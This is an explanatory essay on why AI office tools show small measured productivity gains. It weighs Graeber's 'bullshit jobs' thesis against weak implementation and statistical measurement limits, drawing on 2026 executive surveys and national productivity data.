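# Bullshit jobs, and whether low measured output in office work reflects the work or the tools

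## The dispute and how office output is measured

Many offices now use AI tools to draft, summarise and search text, and most started after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Company accounts and national statistics show only a small rise in output from these tools, and people disagree about why. One explanation draws on the anthropologist David Graeber, who argued that many modern jobs are "bullshit jobs", meaning paid work so pointless, unnecessary or harmful that even the person doing it cannot justify it. If he was right, speeding up such work may add nothing to what the economy produces.

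The question came up in that form in February 2026, in an online discussion of a magazine article, *Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment* (Rogelberg, 2026), which reported that executives saw no effect of AI on jobs or productivity. Some readers took this as a repeat of the 1970s and 1980s, when office computers were slow to raise productivity. One reader, citing Graeber, asked whether AI might be making the average office worker faster at work that has no economic value. Another agreed, saying that helping someone write a report three times as fast improves nothing if nobody reads it.

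Others blamed the tools. They thought AI had impressed mostly programmers, while other office staff knew it mainly through Copilot, the AI tool built into Microsoft's office software, which these readers considered very poor. One reader described an incident from that same day. An assistant was sending a courier to collect medical records, and the AI filled in an unneeded address, which belonged to a different doctor with the same name. The assistant caught the mistake, but the reader reckoned that such mistakes used up most of the time the tool saved. Another reader suspected that people were doing the same amount of work with less strain.

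Anecdotes from self-selected readers cannot settle the dispute, but they contain three explanations for low measured gains from AI. The work explanation is that AI speeds up work of little value, or that such work fills the time it frees. The implementation explanation is that the tools are weak, little used, badly taught or added to unchanged procedures. The measurement explanation is that the gains exist but accounts and statistics miss them. In one version of this, the productivity J-curve, firms pay for training and reorganisation before a technology pays off, and statisticians do not count that investment as output.

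### Output per hour

The dispute is about labour productivity, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity Measures* defines as the ratio of output to hours worked. Output means the value of goods and services in money, corrected for price changes.

Suppose ten people in an office handle claims for insurance companies, each working 40 hours a week, for a total of 400 hours. Together they settle 800 claims a week, and the insurers pay $50 for each. Output is $40,000 a week and labour productivity is $100 an hour, though a full calculation would first subtract the cost of the goods and services the office buys. If the office raises its fee to $52.50 and still settles 800 claims, it takes in $42,000, but adjusting for the higher price brings output back to $40,000. If the staff instead settle 840 claims in the same hours, productivity rises to $105 an hour.

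Suppose an AI tool saves everyone two hours a week, or 5 percent of their time. Measured productivity rises by about 5 percent if they use those hours to settle more claims, or if they go home two hours early and the office pays them for 38 hours. If they stay at their desks and settle the same 800 claims, productivity doesn't change, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts all time at work as hours, including coffee breaks and time when machines are down.

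### Work that nobody buys

The claims office is an easy case because each claim has a price. Much office work is done for the worker's own employer and has no price. The United Nations' *Enterprises, establishments and industries*, a draft chapter of the 2025 System of National Accounts (the rulebook that statistical agencies share), calls this work "ancillary activities". They include keeping records and accounts, purchasing, hiring and paying staff, and promoting sales. When a company does such work on the same site as its main business, statisticians record no output for it and count the clerks' labour as an input to the main business. Cutting the time an internal report takes from a day to an hour changes the figures only if the company then sells more or pays for fewer hours.

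Statisticians may give a head office at a separate address its own entry in the accounts, and they then set its output equal to its costs. Suppose a factory makes $10 million worth of goods a year and its head office costs $1 million, all of it pay. Leaving materials aside, the accounts show $1 million of output for the head office and $9 million for the factory. New software then lets half the head-office staff do all the work, and the other half leave. The head office's output falls to $500,000 and the factory's rises to $9.5 million. Measured output per hour stays the same at the head office, where the improvement happened, and the factory appears to have become more productive. The company's total is still correct, at $10 million produced in fewer hours.

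The United Nations chapter concedes that this may be a serious disadvantage for studying how information technology affects productivity, since handling information is a typical ancillary activity. It adds that recording the activity separately would leave total value added unchanged. So the rule can hide where a gain arises, but not a gain that reaches customers or the payroll. For private companies, unpriced office work supports the measurement explanation less than one might expect.

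### Output valued at the wage bill

The output of public offices is harder to measure because citizens usually pay nothing for the service. Under the draft rules in the UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024), the value of a free public service is the sum of what it costs to provide: pay, purchases, wear on buildings and equipment, some taxes and a return on the assets.

If an office's output is measured by its costs and pay is its only cost, no improvement in the work can raise measured output per hour. With an hourly wage of *w* and *L* hours worked, output is *w* × *L*, so output per hour is always *w*. For example, a benefits office with ten clerks who work 400 hours a week at $30 an hour has a recorded output of $12,000. If an AI tool lets the clerks process 1,000 applications a week instead of 800, recorded output is still $12,000, or $30 an hour. If the manager keeps to 800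 applications and lets two clerks go, hours drop to 320 and output to $9,600, which is again $30 an hour. A pay rise does not raise the figure either, because the correction for price changes removes it.

Kuosmanen and Zhou (2025), in *Paradoxes of the public sector productivity measurement*, argue that a figure based on costs can even fall when the work improves. They use total factor productivity, which compares output with what the labour and equipment together can produce. With output set equal to cost, it becomes

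(*rK* + *wL*) / *f*(*K*, *L*)

where *K* is equipment and buildings, *L* is labour, *r* and *w* are their prices, and *f* is the most that those inputs can produce with the technology of the day. One of their examples is a public clinic that adopts a free AI chatbot to screen patients' inquiries. The staff get through more cases, so *f* goes up, while the costs in the numerator stay where they were. If *f* rises from $12,000 to $15,000 worth of care a week and costs remain at $12,000, measured productivity drops from 1 to 0.8.

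The proof depends on including the better technology in the denominator. If statisticians count only staff and equipment, they leave out the chatbot and the figure stays flat, as the economist Erwin Diewert had argued earlier. Kuosmanen and Zhou point out that the published figures for education and for health and social work in Britain and Finland fell substantially between 1995 and 2020. This is evidence against a flat figure, though a real decline in those services would produce the same fall. Whether the figure stays flat or falls, it does not record the clinic's gain.

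Estimating output from pay has hardly any bearing on the effect of AI recorded in the main American figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves government, private households and most non-profit bodies out of its business-sector statistics because output estimated this way "will tend to imply little or no productivity growth". In Britain, the Office for National Statistics assumes that output equals inputs for about a third of public services, including defence and immigration. For the rest, it counts activities, such as hospital treatments, and weights each by what it cost in an earlier year. Such a count can show that an office has become faster, provided that the number of cases is a fair sign of the work done.

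The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) shows how removing unnecessary work can look like a fall in productivity. When Universal Credit replaced six British benefits, one claimant file replaced several. If statisticians had kept counting files, with equal cost weights and unchanged inputs, measured productivity could have fallen by up to 86 percent, although the reform was meant to remove duplicate work. The Office for National Statistics dropped the count in 2018 and went back to setting output equal to inputs. The review recommends weighting files by the value of the benefits they deliver. Similarly, an office that uses AI to get rid of pointless paperwork can look less productive on a count of paperwork than an office that uses it to produce more.

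### Better work at the same price

Statisticians turn money into a volume of output by dividing by a price index, so the result depends on what they treat as a price change. *New Producer Price Indexes for Management Consulting Services*, an older description of the American index for consulting, shows a method that captures faster work well. A consulting firm takes one real contract and estimates each month what it would charge to do the same job again. If the job needs fewer hours, the index records a lower price.

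Suppose a consulting job took 100 hours at $200 an hour, and with AI it takes 80. The bill falls from $20,000 to $16,000, and a price index for the whole job falls by 20 percent. Dividing $16,000 by 0.8 gives $20,000 of output from 80 hours, so output per hour correctly rises by 25 percent. An index that followed only the hourly rate would show no price change. Measured output would then be $16,000 for 80 hours, still $200 an hour, and the consulting firm would be in the same position as the benefits office.

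The contract method does less well with quality. If the consultants spend the same 100 hours but use AI to check more data and give better advice, the bill and the index stay the same, and so does recorded output unless someone adjusts for the better advice. Quality is one of the benefits that supporters of the measurement explanation have in mind. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that adopting AI does not guarantee higher productivity, lists it with lower mental strain and a wider range of tasks as benefits that the usual measures may overlook. It replies that an organisation with the wrong mix of people will fail to capture these benefits however anyone measures them. This is a fair point, but it does not show that the unrecorded benefits are small.

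### Six factors

A single formula can hold all three explanations. For an office that keeps its paid hours the same, the gain in measured output per hour is roughly

*s* × *a* × *t* × *r* × *v* × *m*

- *s* is the share of working hours that the tool could help with.
- *a* is the share of those hours in which people actually use it.
- *t* is the share of time it saves in those hours, net of checking.
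- *r* is the share of the freed time that people put to other work.
- *v* is the value of an hour of that other work, relative to the average hour.
- *m* is the share of that value which the accounts or statistics record.

As an illustration, suppose an office works 1,000 hours a week and has a tool that could help with half of them. Staff use the tool for 40 percent of those 500 hours, and it saves a quarter of the time they use it for. That frees 50 hours, or 5 percent of the total. Staff put 60 percent of the freed time, or 30 hours, into other work. That work is worth half as much per hour as the average, so it adds the equivalent of 15 ordinary hours. The accounts record four-fifths of that, or 12 hours. The 5 percent time saving becomes a measured gain of 1.2 percent, even though none of the six factors is extreme.

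The formula leaves out the price of the tool. Each person in the claims office produces about $16,000 of output a month, so a 1.2 percent gain is worth about $190. A $20 monthly subscription, a price mentioned in the February discussion, would cost about a tenth of that gain. Some programmers in the discussion said they needed a $100 plan, which would cost about half of it.

The implementation explanation concerns *a*, *t* and *r*. Staff who have only a poor tool seldom use it, and they save little time when they do because they have to check its output. *t* should also include other people's time. One participant in the February discussion imagined a report that is quicker to write but takes its hundred readers 10 percent longer to read. If the writer saves four hours and each reader used to need half an hour, the readers lose five hours in total and the office is worse off. Salvaggio (2025),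 in *Generative AI's Productivity Myth*, similarly complains that surveys of time saved can easily count work as a saving when one employee avoids it and another picks it up. As for *r*, a participant described office staff who finish a task sooner and then wait, because the next step depends on somebody else.

The work explanation concerns *v*, and under the formula the usual argument for it needs correcting. Speeding up a pointless report still frees real hours, and if the writer spends them on something useful, the office gains as much as if the report had mattered. The gain is lost only when the freed hours go into more pointless reports. (Dropping the report would free all of its hours, whereas the tool frees perhaps a quarter of them.) Showing that much office work is pointless is therefore not enough, because the average hour already includes that work. If freed time spreads over the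 same mix of tasks as before, *v* is 1. The work explanation holds only if the extra hour is worth less than the average one.

That may well be so, since people tend to do their most important work first and the rest when they have time. Freed time can also go into competitive work, which benefits one party at another's expense. An hour spent improving a sales pitch may be worth a great deal to the firm that wins the customer, but nothing to the economy as a whole if a rival loses that customer. The value of *v* therefore depends on whether it is measured for the firm or for the whole economy.

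The measurement explanation concerns *m*, which usually lies between 0, for an office whose output statisticians set equal to its wage bill, and 1, for one like the claims office that sells all its work at a known price. But *m* can go above 1. A report that a client pays for and never opens counts at its full price, so producing useless reports for sale faster would raise measured productivity. The work explanation therefore fits internal paperwork better than it fits services that firms sell.

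The boundary between *r* and *v* is not sharp. When someone is idle because the office has no worthwhile work left, *r* is low. This looks like poor management, but the cause is closer to the one Graeber had in mind. *s* is not specific to any of the three explanations, though a weak tool lowers it too.

Because the factors multiply, very different offices can report the same result. In each row below, one explanation does nearly all the damage:

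| Main cause | *s* | *a* | *t* | *r* | *v* | *m* | Hours freed | Real gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 1 | 10% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Implementation | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Measurement | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.15 | 10% | 8% | 1.2% |

A manager who sees only the last column cannot tell the three offices apart. Records of how staff spend their time would identify the office with the implementation problem, because the tool frees far fewer hours there. They would not separate the other two, where staff save a tenth of their time and put most of it into other work. Telling those two apart requires looking at downstream outcomes, which are results that the people the office serves would notice, such as cases settled, errors or sales. If these have improved much more than the accounts show,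 the gain is missing from the accounts. If they have barely moved, the extra work was not worth much.

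## What firms and national statistics reported in 2026

The three offices in that table are hypothetical. For real firms, the nearest equivalent to the last column is executives' estimates of how AI had changed productivity at their own companies. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that put the same questions to almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent of the executives said AI had not affected labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent said it had not affected employment.

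### How much firms use AI

The reported share of firms using AI depends on who answers the survey and what counts as AI. The consultancy McKinsey found in a paid internet survey that 88 percent of organisations used it in 2025, while a US Census Bureau survey found that about 18 percent of businesses did that December. Yotzov and colleagues distrust both figures, because impostors can fill paid panels of "executives", and the person who completes the Census form usually isn't an executive and may not know whether the firm uses AI. For their own survey, their American and British partners recruited executives by telephone, confirmed their positions and paid them nothing, but the survey also counted robots and self-driving vehicles as AI. Only 41 percent of firms used language models to generate text, the use most relevant to the dispute about office work.

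The executives used AI themselves for about 1.5 hours in a typical week. Twenty-eight percent never used it, 41 percent used it for up to an hour, 24 percent for one to five hours and 7 percent for longer. Employees gave similar answers, averaging 1.8 hours in a survey of about 3,000 American workers and two hours in a survey of about 2,000 British workers.

Light use explains much of why a gain is small. Suppose AI cuts the time a task takes by a quarter. An employee who works with it for 1.8 hours a week then does work that used to take 2.4 hours, which frees 0.6 hours, or 1.5 percent of a 40-hour week. Under the assumptions used to illustrate the formula, the measured gain would be just under 0.4 percent. Even if the other work were worth as much as the average hour, the gain would be only 0.7 percent. If AI instead halved the time, the gain would be about 1.1 percent under the original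 assumptions.

Low use is part of the implementation explanation, but these figures do not show why use is low. People may have poor tools, no training, or little work worth speeding up.

### What the executives estimated

Executives answered the productivity question by choosing among five bands, from a fall of more than 5 percent to a rise of more than 5 percent. Yotzov and colleagues counted the outer bands as changes of 7.5 percent, the inner ones as changes of 2.5 percent and "no impact" as zero. The average gain was 0.29 percent over three years. It was between 0.24 and 0.29 percent in the United States, Britain and Germany, and 0.49 percent in Australia. British firms in information and communications reported a gain of 0.8 percent.

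This method measures small gains poorly. An executive whose firm became half a percent more productive would probably not notice and would choose "no impact". If every firm that chose "no impact" had gained half a percent, the true average would be over 0.7 percent, more than twice the published average. An enthusiastic executive may also overstate the gain by crediting AI with a good year that had other causes.

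The question also defined productivity as the volume of sales per employee. If the claims staff from the earlier example go home two hours early, sales per employee stay the same, and an executive could correctly report no impact.

To show that their respondents are reliable, Yotzov and colleagues compared ten years of answers from the American and British panels with national output and employment, and found that the answers tracked the national figures. Executives also made good forecasts of their own firms' sales and staffing a year ahead. This is good evidence that they know their firms, but weaker evidence about AI, because executives can check a sales forecast against next year's accounts, while the accounts don't show how much of a change in sales came from AI. In a March revision, Yotzov and colleagues defend the method by arguing that knowledge of AI's effects is scattered across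 the economy, and that senior executives are likely to have informed views about their own part of it. That is reasonable, and few other sources cover so many ordinary firms.

The researchers planned to run the survey twice a year. By the summer 2026 round, it covered nearly 9,000 executives and had expanded to Canada, Mexico and South Africa.

| | Winter 2025–26 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives surveyed | almost 6,000 in 4 countries | nearly 9,000 in 7 countries |
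| Firms using AI | 69% | 78% |
| Executives' own use | 1.5 hours a week | 2.1 hours a week |
| Productivity gain, past three years | 0.29% in total | 0.2% a year |
| Productivity gain expected, next three years | 1.4% in total | 0.6% a year |

A gain of 0.2 percent a year for three years adds up to about 0.6 percent, twice the winter figure. Some of the difference may come from the new countries, and some from rounding, since 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. Still, one would expect a larger gain if people are using the tools more. Executives also became more hopeful. They expected 0.6 percent a year, or about 1.8 percent over the next three years, up from 1.4 percent in the winter.

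In the summer round, American firms expected to spend an average of $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026, but 2 percent of firms accounted for more than half of all spending. If the gains are as concentrated as the spending, a survey that mostly reaches ordinary firms could miss much of the gains. Executives predicted that AI would have almost no net effect on employment over the next three years, but more than 40 percent expected it to add or cut jobs at their own firm, so the average hides changes in opposite directions.

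### Reported gains and implied gains

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 American finance executives about the same effect in two ways. Near the end of 2025 they asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed the firm's revenue and how much it had changed the number of employees. From those two answers they calculated an implied gain:

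implied gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1 percent and let it manage with 0.5 percent fewer people, the implied gain in revenue per worker is 1.5 percent. That gain can include price rises.

The *Internet Appendix to "Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce"* (2026) reports that executives' direct estimates of productivity gains for 2025 averaged 1.8 percent. The revenue and staffing changes they reported for that year implied an average gain of 0.6 percent, only a third as much. For 2026, they directly estimated a gain of 3.0 percent, while the revenue and staffing changes they expected implied 1.8 percent.

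Baslandze and colleagues favour a version of the measurement explanation. They think revenue lags because staff are still spending time on learning and experiments, and because some improvements in quality have yet to show up in sales. In all four sectors they studied, the direct estimates for 2025 are close to the implied gains expected for 2026, which would fit a one-year delay. But the 2026 figures were forecasts by the same people in the same survey. Executives who believed that faster work would raise sales the next year would give these answers even if the sales never came. The firms' actual revenue for 2026 will be a much better test.

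A further difficulty is that a J-curve requires a large investment. The median firm with fewer than 500 workers expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm $258, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. *AI, productivity, and work*, a shorter account by the same researchers, calls adoption "broad but shallow". Low spending does not rule out a J-curve, because much of the cost of reorganising is staff time, which an AI budget would not include. But it suggests that many firms have bought a tool and changed little else, as the implementation explanation predicts.

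If the implementation explanation is right, the direct estimates are too high and the implied ones are closer to the truth. A finance executive sees the time saved on a report, but not the checking and waiting that offset part of it. Firms that had not invested in AI mainly cited immature technology, untrained staff, privacy and doubts about what AI could do. Mark Ma, who studies technology in business, describes a different management failure in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). He and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews alongside company finances and layoff announcements, and found that firms whose employees felt better about AI were more productive. He argues that AI-related layoffs destroy this goodwill. Low productivity could also make employees feel worse about AI, since those at a struggling firm have more reason to fear that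 it will replace them.

If the work explanation is right, the direct estimates are correct and staff do produce more per person, but the extra output is internal reports and presentations, and customers buy no more than before. One result from Baslandze and colleagues fits this well. They asked firms why they had invested in AI and compared the answers with the implied gains for 2025. Firms that rated developing products as a very important reason had gains about 0.8 percentage points higher than other firms in the same sector, and so did firms that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Firms that wanted more efficient production, lower labour costs or better management decisions had no detectable advantage. So revenue per worker rose where firms used AI on things that customers pay for, but did not rise noticeably where they wanted to do existing work more cheaply.

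This is suggestive, but it comes from about 350 firms, and the same executive reported both the motive for investing and the gain. Firms that invested for efficiency did expect to gain about one percentage point in 2026. Some of the revenue from reaching customers may also have come from competitive work that took it from rivals, in which case even the implied 0.6 percent is too high for the economy as a whole. Executives at large firms thought that AI had increased the time staff spent on higher-value tasks by 1.2 percent in 2025, and those at smaller firms by 1.5 percent. This counts against the work explanation, though each executive decided what "higher-value" meant.

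The gap may also arise because the direct question is easier to answer. It is easy to see that a task has become faster but hard to say what part of a year's revenue came from AI, so a careful executive will choose "little to no change" and the researchers will count it as zero. Baslandze and colleagues tried other ways of converting the bands into numbers and got similar results, but no conversion can recover a gain that the executive did not see. Each of the three explanations can produce such a gap, so the gap alone does not favour any of them.

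### American productivity

U.S. productivity growth is faster than it was in the 2010s and close to its long-run average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). In December it revised the figure to 2.4 percent, with output up 2.6 percent and hours up 0.2 percent (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947.

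AI may explain some of the extra 0.8 points a year, but the timing is wrong for it to explain most of the gain, because the bureau's comparison starts three years before ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity "appear[s] to be small so far" and that the pickup probably has causes that came before generative AI. They add that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but they think large and lasting effects are likely. Ma's article mentions remote work and staff cuts in the technology sector as other possible causes.

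Executives attribute 0.2 points of annual growth to AI, which is too little for national statistics to confirm or refute. The bureau's revision raised the annual growth figure by 0.3 points, and it raised the annualised rate for the third quarter from 3.6 to 4.9 percent. An effect as small as 0.2 points would be undetectable in any single year, and over several years it would be hard to separate from other changes.

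Industry figures are more useful, because AI should raise productivity more in some industries than in others. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1 percent over the year, though the bureau warns that this figure is not directly comparable with the others because it measures factory output differently. The information sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker rose 13.7 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.17 percent for the whole economy, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

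Growth in the sector has been 7.68 percent a year since 2010, compared with 1.22 percent for the economy, so its recent growth is about 6 points above its normal rate. The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but going by the blog's data, each of them produced about $585,000 a year in early 2024, four times the average. The sector therefore accounts for about 7 percent of output at constant prices, and its 6 points of extra growth add roughly 0.4 points to the national rate.

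This estimate is rough, but it is larger than the effect executives report, and it may have little to do with faster office work. Data centres sell computing power to AI companies and employ few people, so an AI boom raises output per worker in this sector even if customers get nothing useful from the tools. Carollo and colleagues find that companies that produce AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. AI may also have made the sector's programmers more productive, but output per worker does not separate the two effects.

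### Whether the gains are still low

What executives say about AI depends partly on their audience. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity improvements on earnings calls with investors, even though the effect is not clear in aggregate data. Investors may reward a company that appears to be using AI well, while executives gain little by impressing a central bank in a survey, so the survey answers are probably a better guide to the typical firm. Those answers are still impressions, and employees who answered the same questions for Yotzov and colleagues gave AI more credit for past productivity gains than the executives did.

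*Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point* (Long, 2026) describes a study by Tania Babina and colleagues in which firms that increased their investment in AI had productivity growth about one percentage point a year faster, five times the average gain in the summer survey. Some of the difference may reflect which firms invest. In the British data of Yotzov and colleagues, larger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI, as were firms whose productivity had grown faster in 2025.

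"Low gains" is still a fair description of the typical firm. Executives put the benefit at about half a percent over three years, and most notice none. The description is less accurate than it was in the winter, and it may be wrong for the small group of firms that do most of the spending. The executives' answers are good evidence that few firms have noticed AI changing their sales or staffing, but they don't measure how many hours the tools have freed or whether people used those hours for anything worthwhile. The work explanation and the implementation explanation differ on those two questions.

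## Graeber's argument that many office jobs are pointless

The idea that freed office hours may be worth little comes from a magazine essay, Graeber's *On the Phenomenon of Bullshit Jobs* (2013). It begins with the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that technology would bring a 15-hour working week. Graeber wrote that Keynes expected this by the end of the twentieth century, though Keynes was writing about life a hundred years ahead. Graeber thought Keynes had been right about the technology, and asked why people in rich countries still worked 40 hours or more.

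Graeber rejected the usual answer, that people chose to buy more things instead of working less, because few of the new jobs had much to do with making or delivering things to buy. According to a report he cited on American employment between 1910 and 2000, the numbers of farm workers, industrial workers and domestic servants collapsed, while "professional, managerial, clerical, sales, and service workers" grew from a quarter of all employment to three quarters. He concluded that machines had taken over much of the productive work, and that pointless jobs had multiplied to fill the time.

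The figures aren't enough to support that conclusion, because the growing group includes doctors, teachers and waiters. Graeber (2018) partly answers this in *Bullshit Jobs*, the book that grew out of the essay, with a chart by the library scientist Robert Taylor, who separated information work from other services. Waiters, barbers, shop assistants and similar workers stayed at about 20 percent of the workforce for over a century, while information work grew fast. But Taylor counted scientists, teachers and librarians as information workers, and his data stop around 1990. They show that office work grew but not that the additional work was useless, a claim for which Graeber relied on what workers told him.

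### The worker as judge

Graeber's model case is Kurt, who works for a subcontractor of a subcontractor of a subcontractor of the German military. When a soldier moves to an office two doors down the hall, Kurt rents a car, drives 100 to 500 kilometres to the barracks and packs the soldier's computer into a box. A man from another company carries the box to the new room, and Kurt unpacks it. Kurt estimates that two people drive for six to ten hours between them, fill in about 15 pages of forms and cost taxpayers over 400 euros to move a computer five metres. He knows that if his job disappeared, the army would have to find a more sensible way to move computers.

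Graeber defined a bullshit job in three steps. He began with work that even the employee cannot justify. That seemed to include a Mafia hit man, so he added that the employee must feel obliged to pretend the job is worthwhile, which a hit man hardly does. He then limited the term to paid employment to exclude burglars and con artists, who have no employer. He also distinguished bullshit jobs from "shit jobs" such as cleaning, in which people do plainly useful work but their employers treat them badly.

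Graeber's definition relies on workers to judge whether their own jobs are pointless, because he thought nobody had found a good way to measure social value and the worker's opinion was the best guide available. He thought anyone who had spent a year or two in an organisation would normally know what the work was for, while managers know less the higher they rise, because more people have reasons to hide things from them. He also assumed that workers are generally correct, not just sincere. Otherwise, he wrote, the same job could be bullshit one day and not the next, depending on the worker's mood.

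*The Plague of Pointless Work*, a review in The Nation, calls this reliance on subjective impressions the book's major weakness, and some of Graeber's own evidence supports the criticism. Simon, one of his most important witnesses, analysed the internal processes of several large banks and found that most people at one of them did not know why they were doing what they were doing. Graeber took this to mean that workers underestimate how much of their work is pointless. But people who don't know what a task is for can just as easily dismiss a useful one. A clerk who checks payments for fraud and never finds any may think the checks are a waste of time, even though they deter people from attempting it.

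The testimonies Graeber collected came from people with something to complain about. He took 124 from online discussions of his essay and gathered over 250 more by asking on Twitter for people who thought they had, or had once had, a bullshit job. He conceded that they might not suit most kinds of statistical analysis. They are good evidence of how a pointless job can come about, but they can't show how common such jobs are.

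### Five types of job, and pointless tasks in useful ones

Graeber sorted the jobs in these accounts into five types:

- Flunkies exist mainly to make someone else look important. A Dutch publisher employed a receptionist whose phone rang about once a day, and who otherwise refilled a dish of mints and wound a clock. Graeber's explanation is that authors and suppliers would not take a publisher seriously if nobody sat at the front desk.
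- Goons pressure or deceive people for an employer, who often needs them only because rivals have them. One call-centre worker charged £6.99 a month for access to credit scores that customers could get free elsewhere.
- Duct tapers deal with the effects of a fault that the organisation could have fixed. At a travel company, someone received new flight timetables by email several times a week and copied them into a spreadsheet by hand.
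- Box tickers let an organisation claim to be doing something that it isn't doing. A consultant charged a drug company about £12,000 for a two-page report to present at a strategy meeting, and the meeting ended before anyone got to it.
- Taskmasters assign work to people who could manage without them, or invent pointless work for others. A middle manager with ten staff spent at least three quarters of his time handing out tasks and checking on them, and he believed that his staff would have worked just as well without him.

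Graeber argues that useful jobs are also filling up with pointless tasks. Many nurses told him that paperwork and meetings took up as much as 80 percent of their time. A woman who organised leisure activities in a care home spent most of her time asking residents what they enjoyed and entering the answers on forms that nobody used. She also played the piano for them before dinner, but her boss cared mainly about the forms.

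Graeber estimated that at least half of all work could stop without any real difference. He took the share of wholly pointless jobs, 37 to 40 percent, from two opinion polls. For the remaining office jobs, he assumed that at least half the work was pointless, because American office workers in a 2016 survey spent only 39 percent of their time on their main duties. If 40 percent of jobs are pointless and a third of the other workers are in offices, the total reaches one half.

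The weak step in the estimate is treating all time outside the main duties as pointless. Email took 16 percent of working time in the survey, but a clerk may settle a claim by email. "Wasteful" meetings took 10 percent and administrative tasks 11 percent. If only those two are pointless, the estimate for all work drops from 50 to about 44 percent. The drop is small because 40 of the 44 points come from the polls, so the estimate depends mainly on their accuracy.

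### Why a firm would pay for nothing

Graeber recognized that a company that wants profits should not hire people it doesn't need, which is a difficulty for his argument. The Soviet Union, by contrast, guaranteed everyone a job, so it isn't surprising that Soviet shops used three clerks to sell a piece of meat.

The Economist made this objection about a day and a half after Graeber's essay appeared. It argued that products and supply chains have become so complex that firms divide office work into small, specialised tasks, as factories did with assembly lines. A clerk who handles one kind of form is so far from the finished product that the work looks meaningless, but the firm could not make the product without it. *Value creation, bullshit jobs and the future of work* (2026), a post on Seth's Blog, argues more generally that a job begins when "someone with the authority to hire" decides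 that it will create more value than it costs in wages, and so, over time, "there are no pointless jobs".

The principle leaves room for Graeber's theory, which he called managerial feudalism, because the person who hires is often spending somebody else's money. A medieval lord took a share of what the peasants produced and used part of it to keep retainers, whose number showed how important he was. Graeber argued that a manager's standing in a large company likewise depends on how many people work under him, so managers hire people first, look for something for them to do afterwards, and resist changes that would reduce their staff.

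Simon gave Graeber the clearest example. At one bank, Simon wrote a program that solved a security problem and presented it to an executive and his 25 consultants. The program automated everything the consultants did by hand, at 5 percent of what the bank paid them. The reception was hostile. Simon said the banks never acted on any of his recommendations, because each would have eliminated jobs that gave some executive a sense of power.

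A worker at the Elephant Tea factory near Marseille told Graeber that he and his colleagues had improved their machines and sped up production by more than 50 percent. Instead of raising wages or expanding the factory, the owner, Unilever, hired more managers. The site had always had two white-collar staff but soon had seven, who walked around taking notes and eventually proposed moving production to Poland. The worker was occupying the factory in protest at the time, so he was hardly neutral. Still, AI could have a similar result, with the gains from faster work paying for more office staff.

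Graeber accepted that in a very competitive market a firm with unnecessary staff would probably not survive. His theory therefore depends on some companies facing little competitive threat. He pointed to finance, where he thought profits came increasingly from fees, interest and rules that banks had helped to write. If he was right, pointless jobs should be common in big banks and rare in small firms whose owners pay wages themselves.

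Graeber replied directly to The Economist with the example of American universities. Between 1985 and 2005 the number of students grew by 56 percent and the number of teachers by 50 percent. Administrators increased by 85 percent and their staff by 240 percent, although teaching had not become two or three times as complicated. He answered those who blamed government regulation by noting that between 1975 and 2005 the number of administrators and managers rose by 135 percent at private colleges but only 66 percent at public ones.

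These figures count against the view that complexity or regulation explains all office growth. They are weak evidence about profit-seeking firms, since most private American universities are non-profit. They also do not show what the additional staff did. Those staff may have run computer systems, raised money or helped students with problems that universities used to ignore. The bank stories are more relevant, but there are only a few.

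Graeber also had a political explanation for why pointless jobs persist. In the essay he wrote that the ruling class regards a happy population with free time as a danger. In the book he argued, more cautiously, that nobody designed the system, but that politicians of every party want more jobs and seldom ask what the jobs are for. He quoted Barack Obama wondering what would become of the one to three million people at health insurers whose work a single public insurer would make unnecessary. Graeber presented this as a president explaining his own health reform, but the interview dates from 2006, when Obama was still a senator. The quotation is evidence that politicians may protect such jobs once they exist, but it does not explain why insurers create them.

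### Three claims that Graeber often runs together

When Graeber called a job pointless, he could mean that the worker sees no point in it, that the employer gains nothing from it, or that society gains nothing from it. These often come apart:

| Job | Worker sees a point | Employer gains | Society gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk deep inside a supply chain, as The Economist describes | No | Yes | Yes |
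| Call-centre worker selling credit scores | No | Yes | No |
| Powerful corporate lawyer, in Graeber's opinion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manager of ten people who don't need one | No | No | No |

The economists' objection applies only to the manager in the last row, because that is the only case where a firm pays for nothing. A poll on whether people think their jobs are useful would put the clerk, the call-centre worker and the manager in the same category, and would miss the lawyer.

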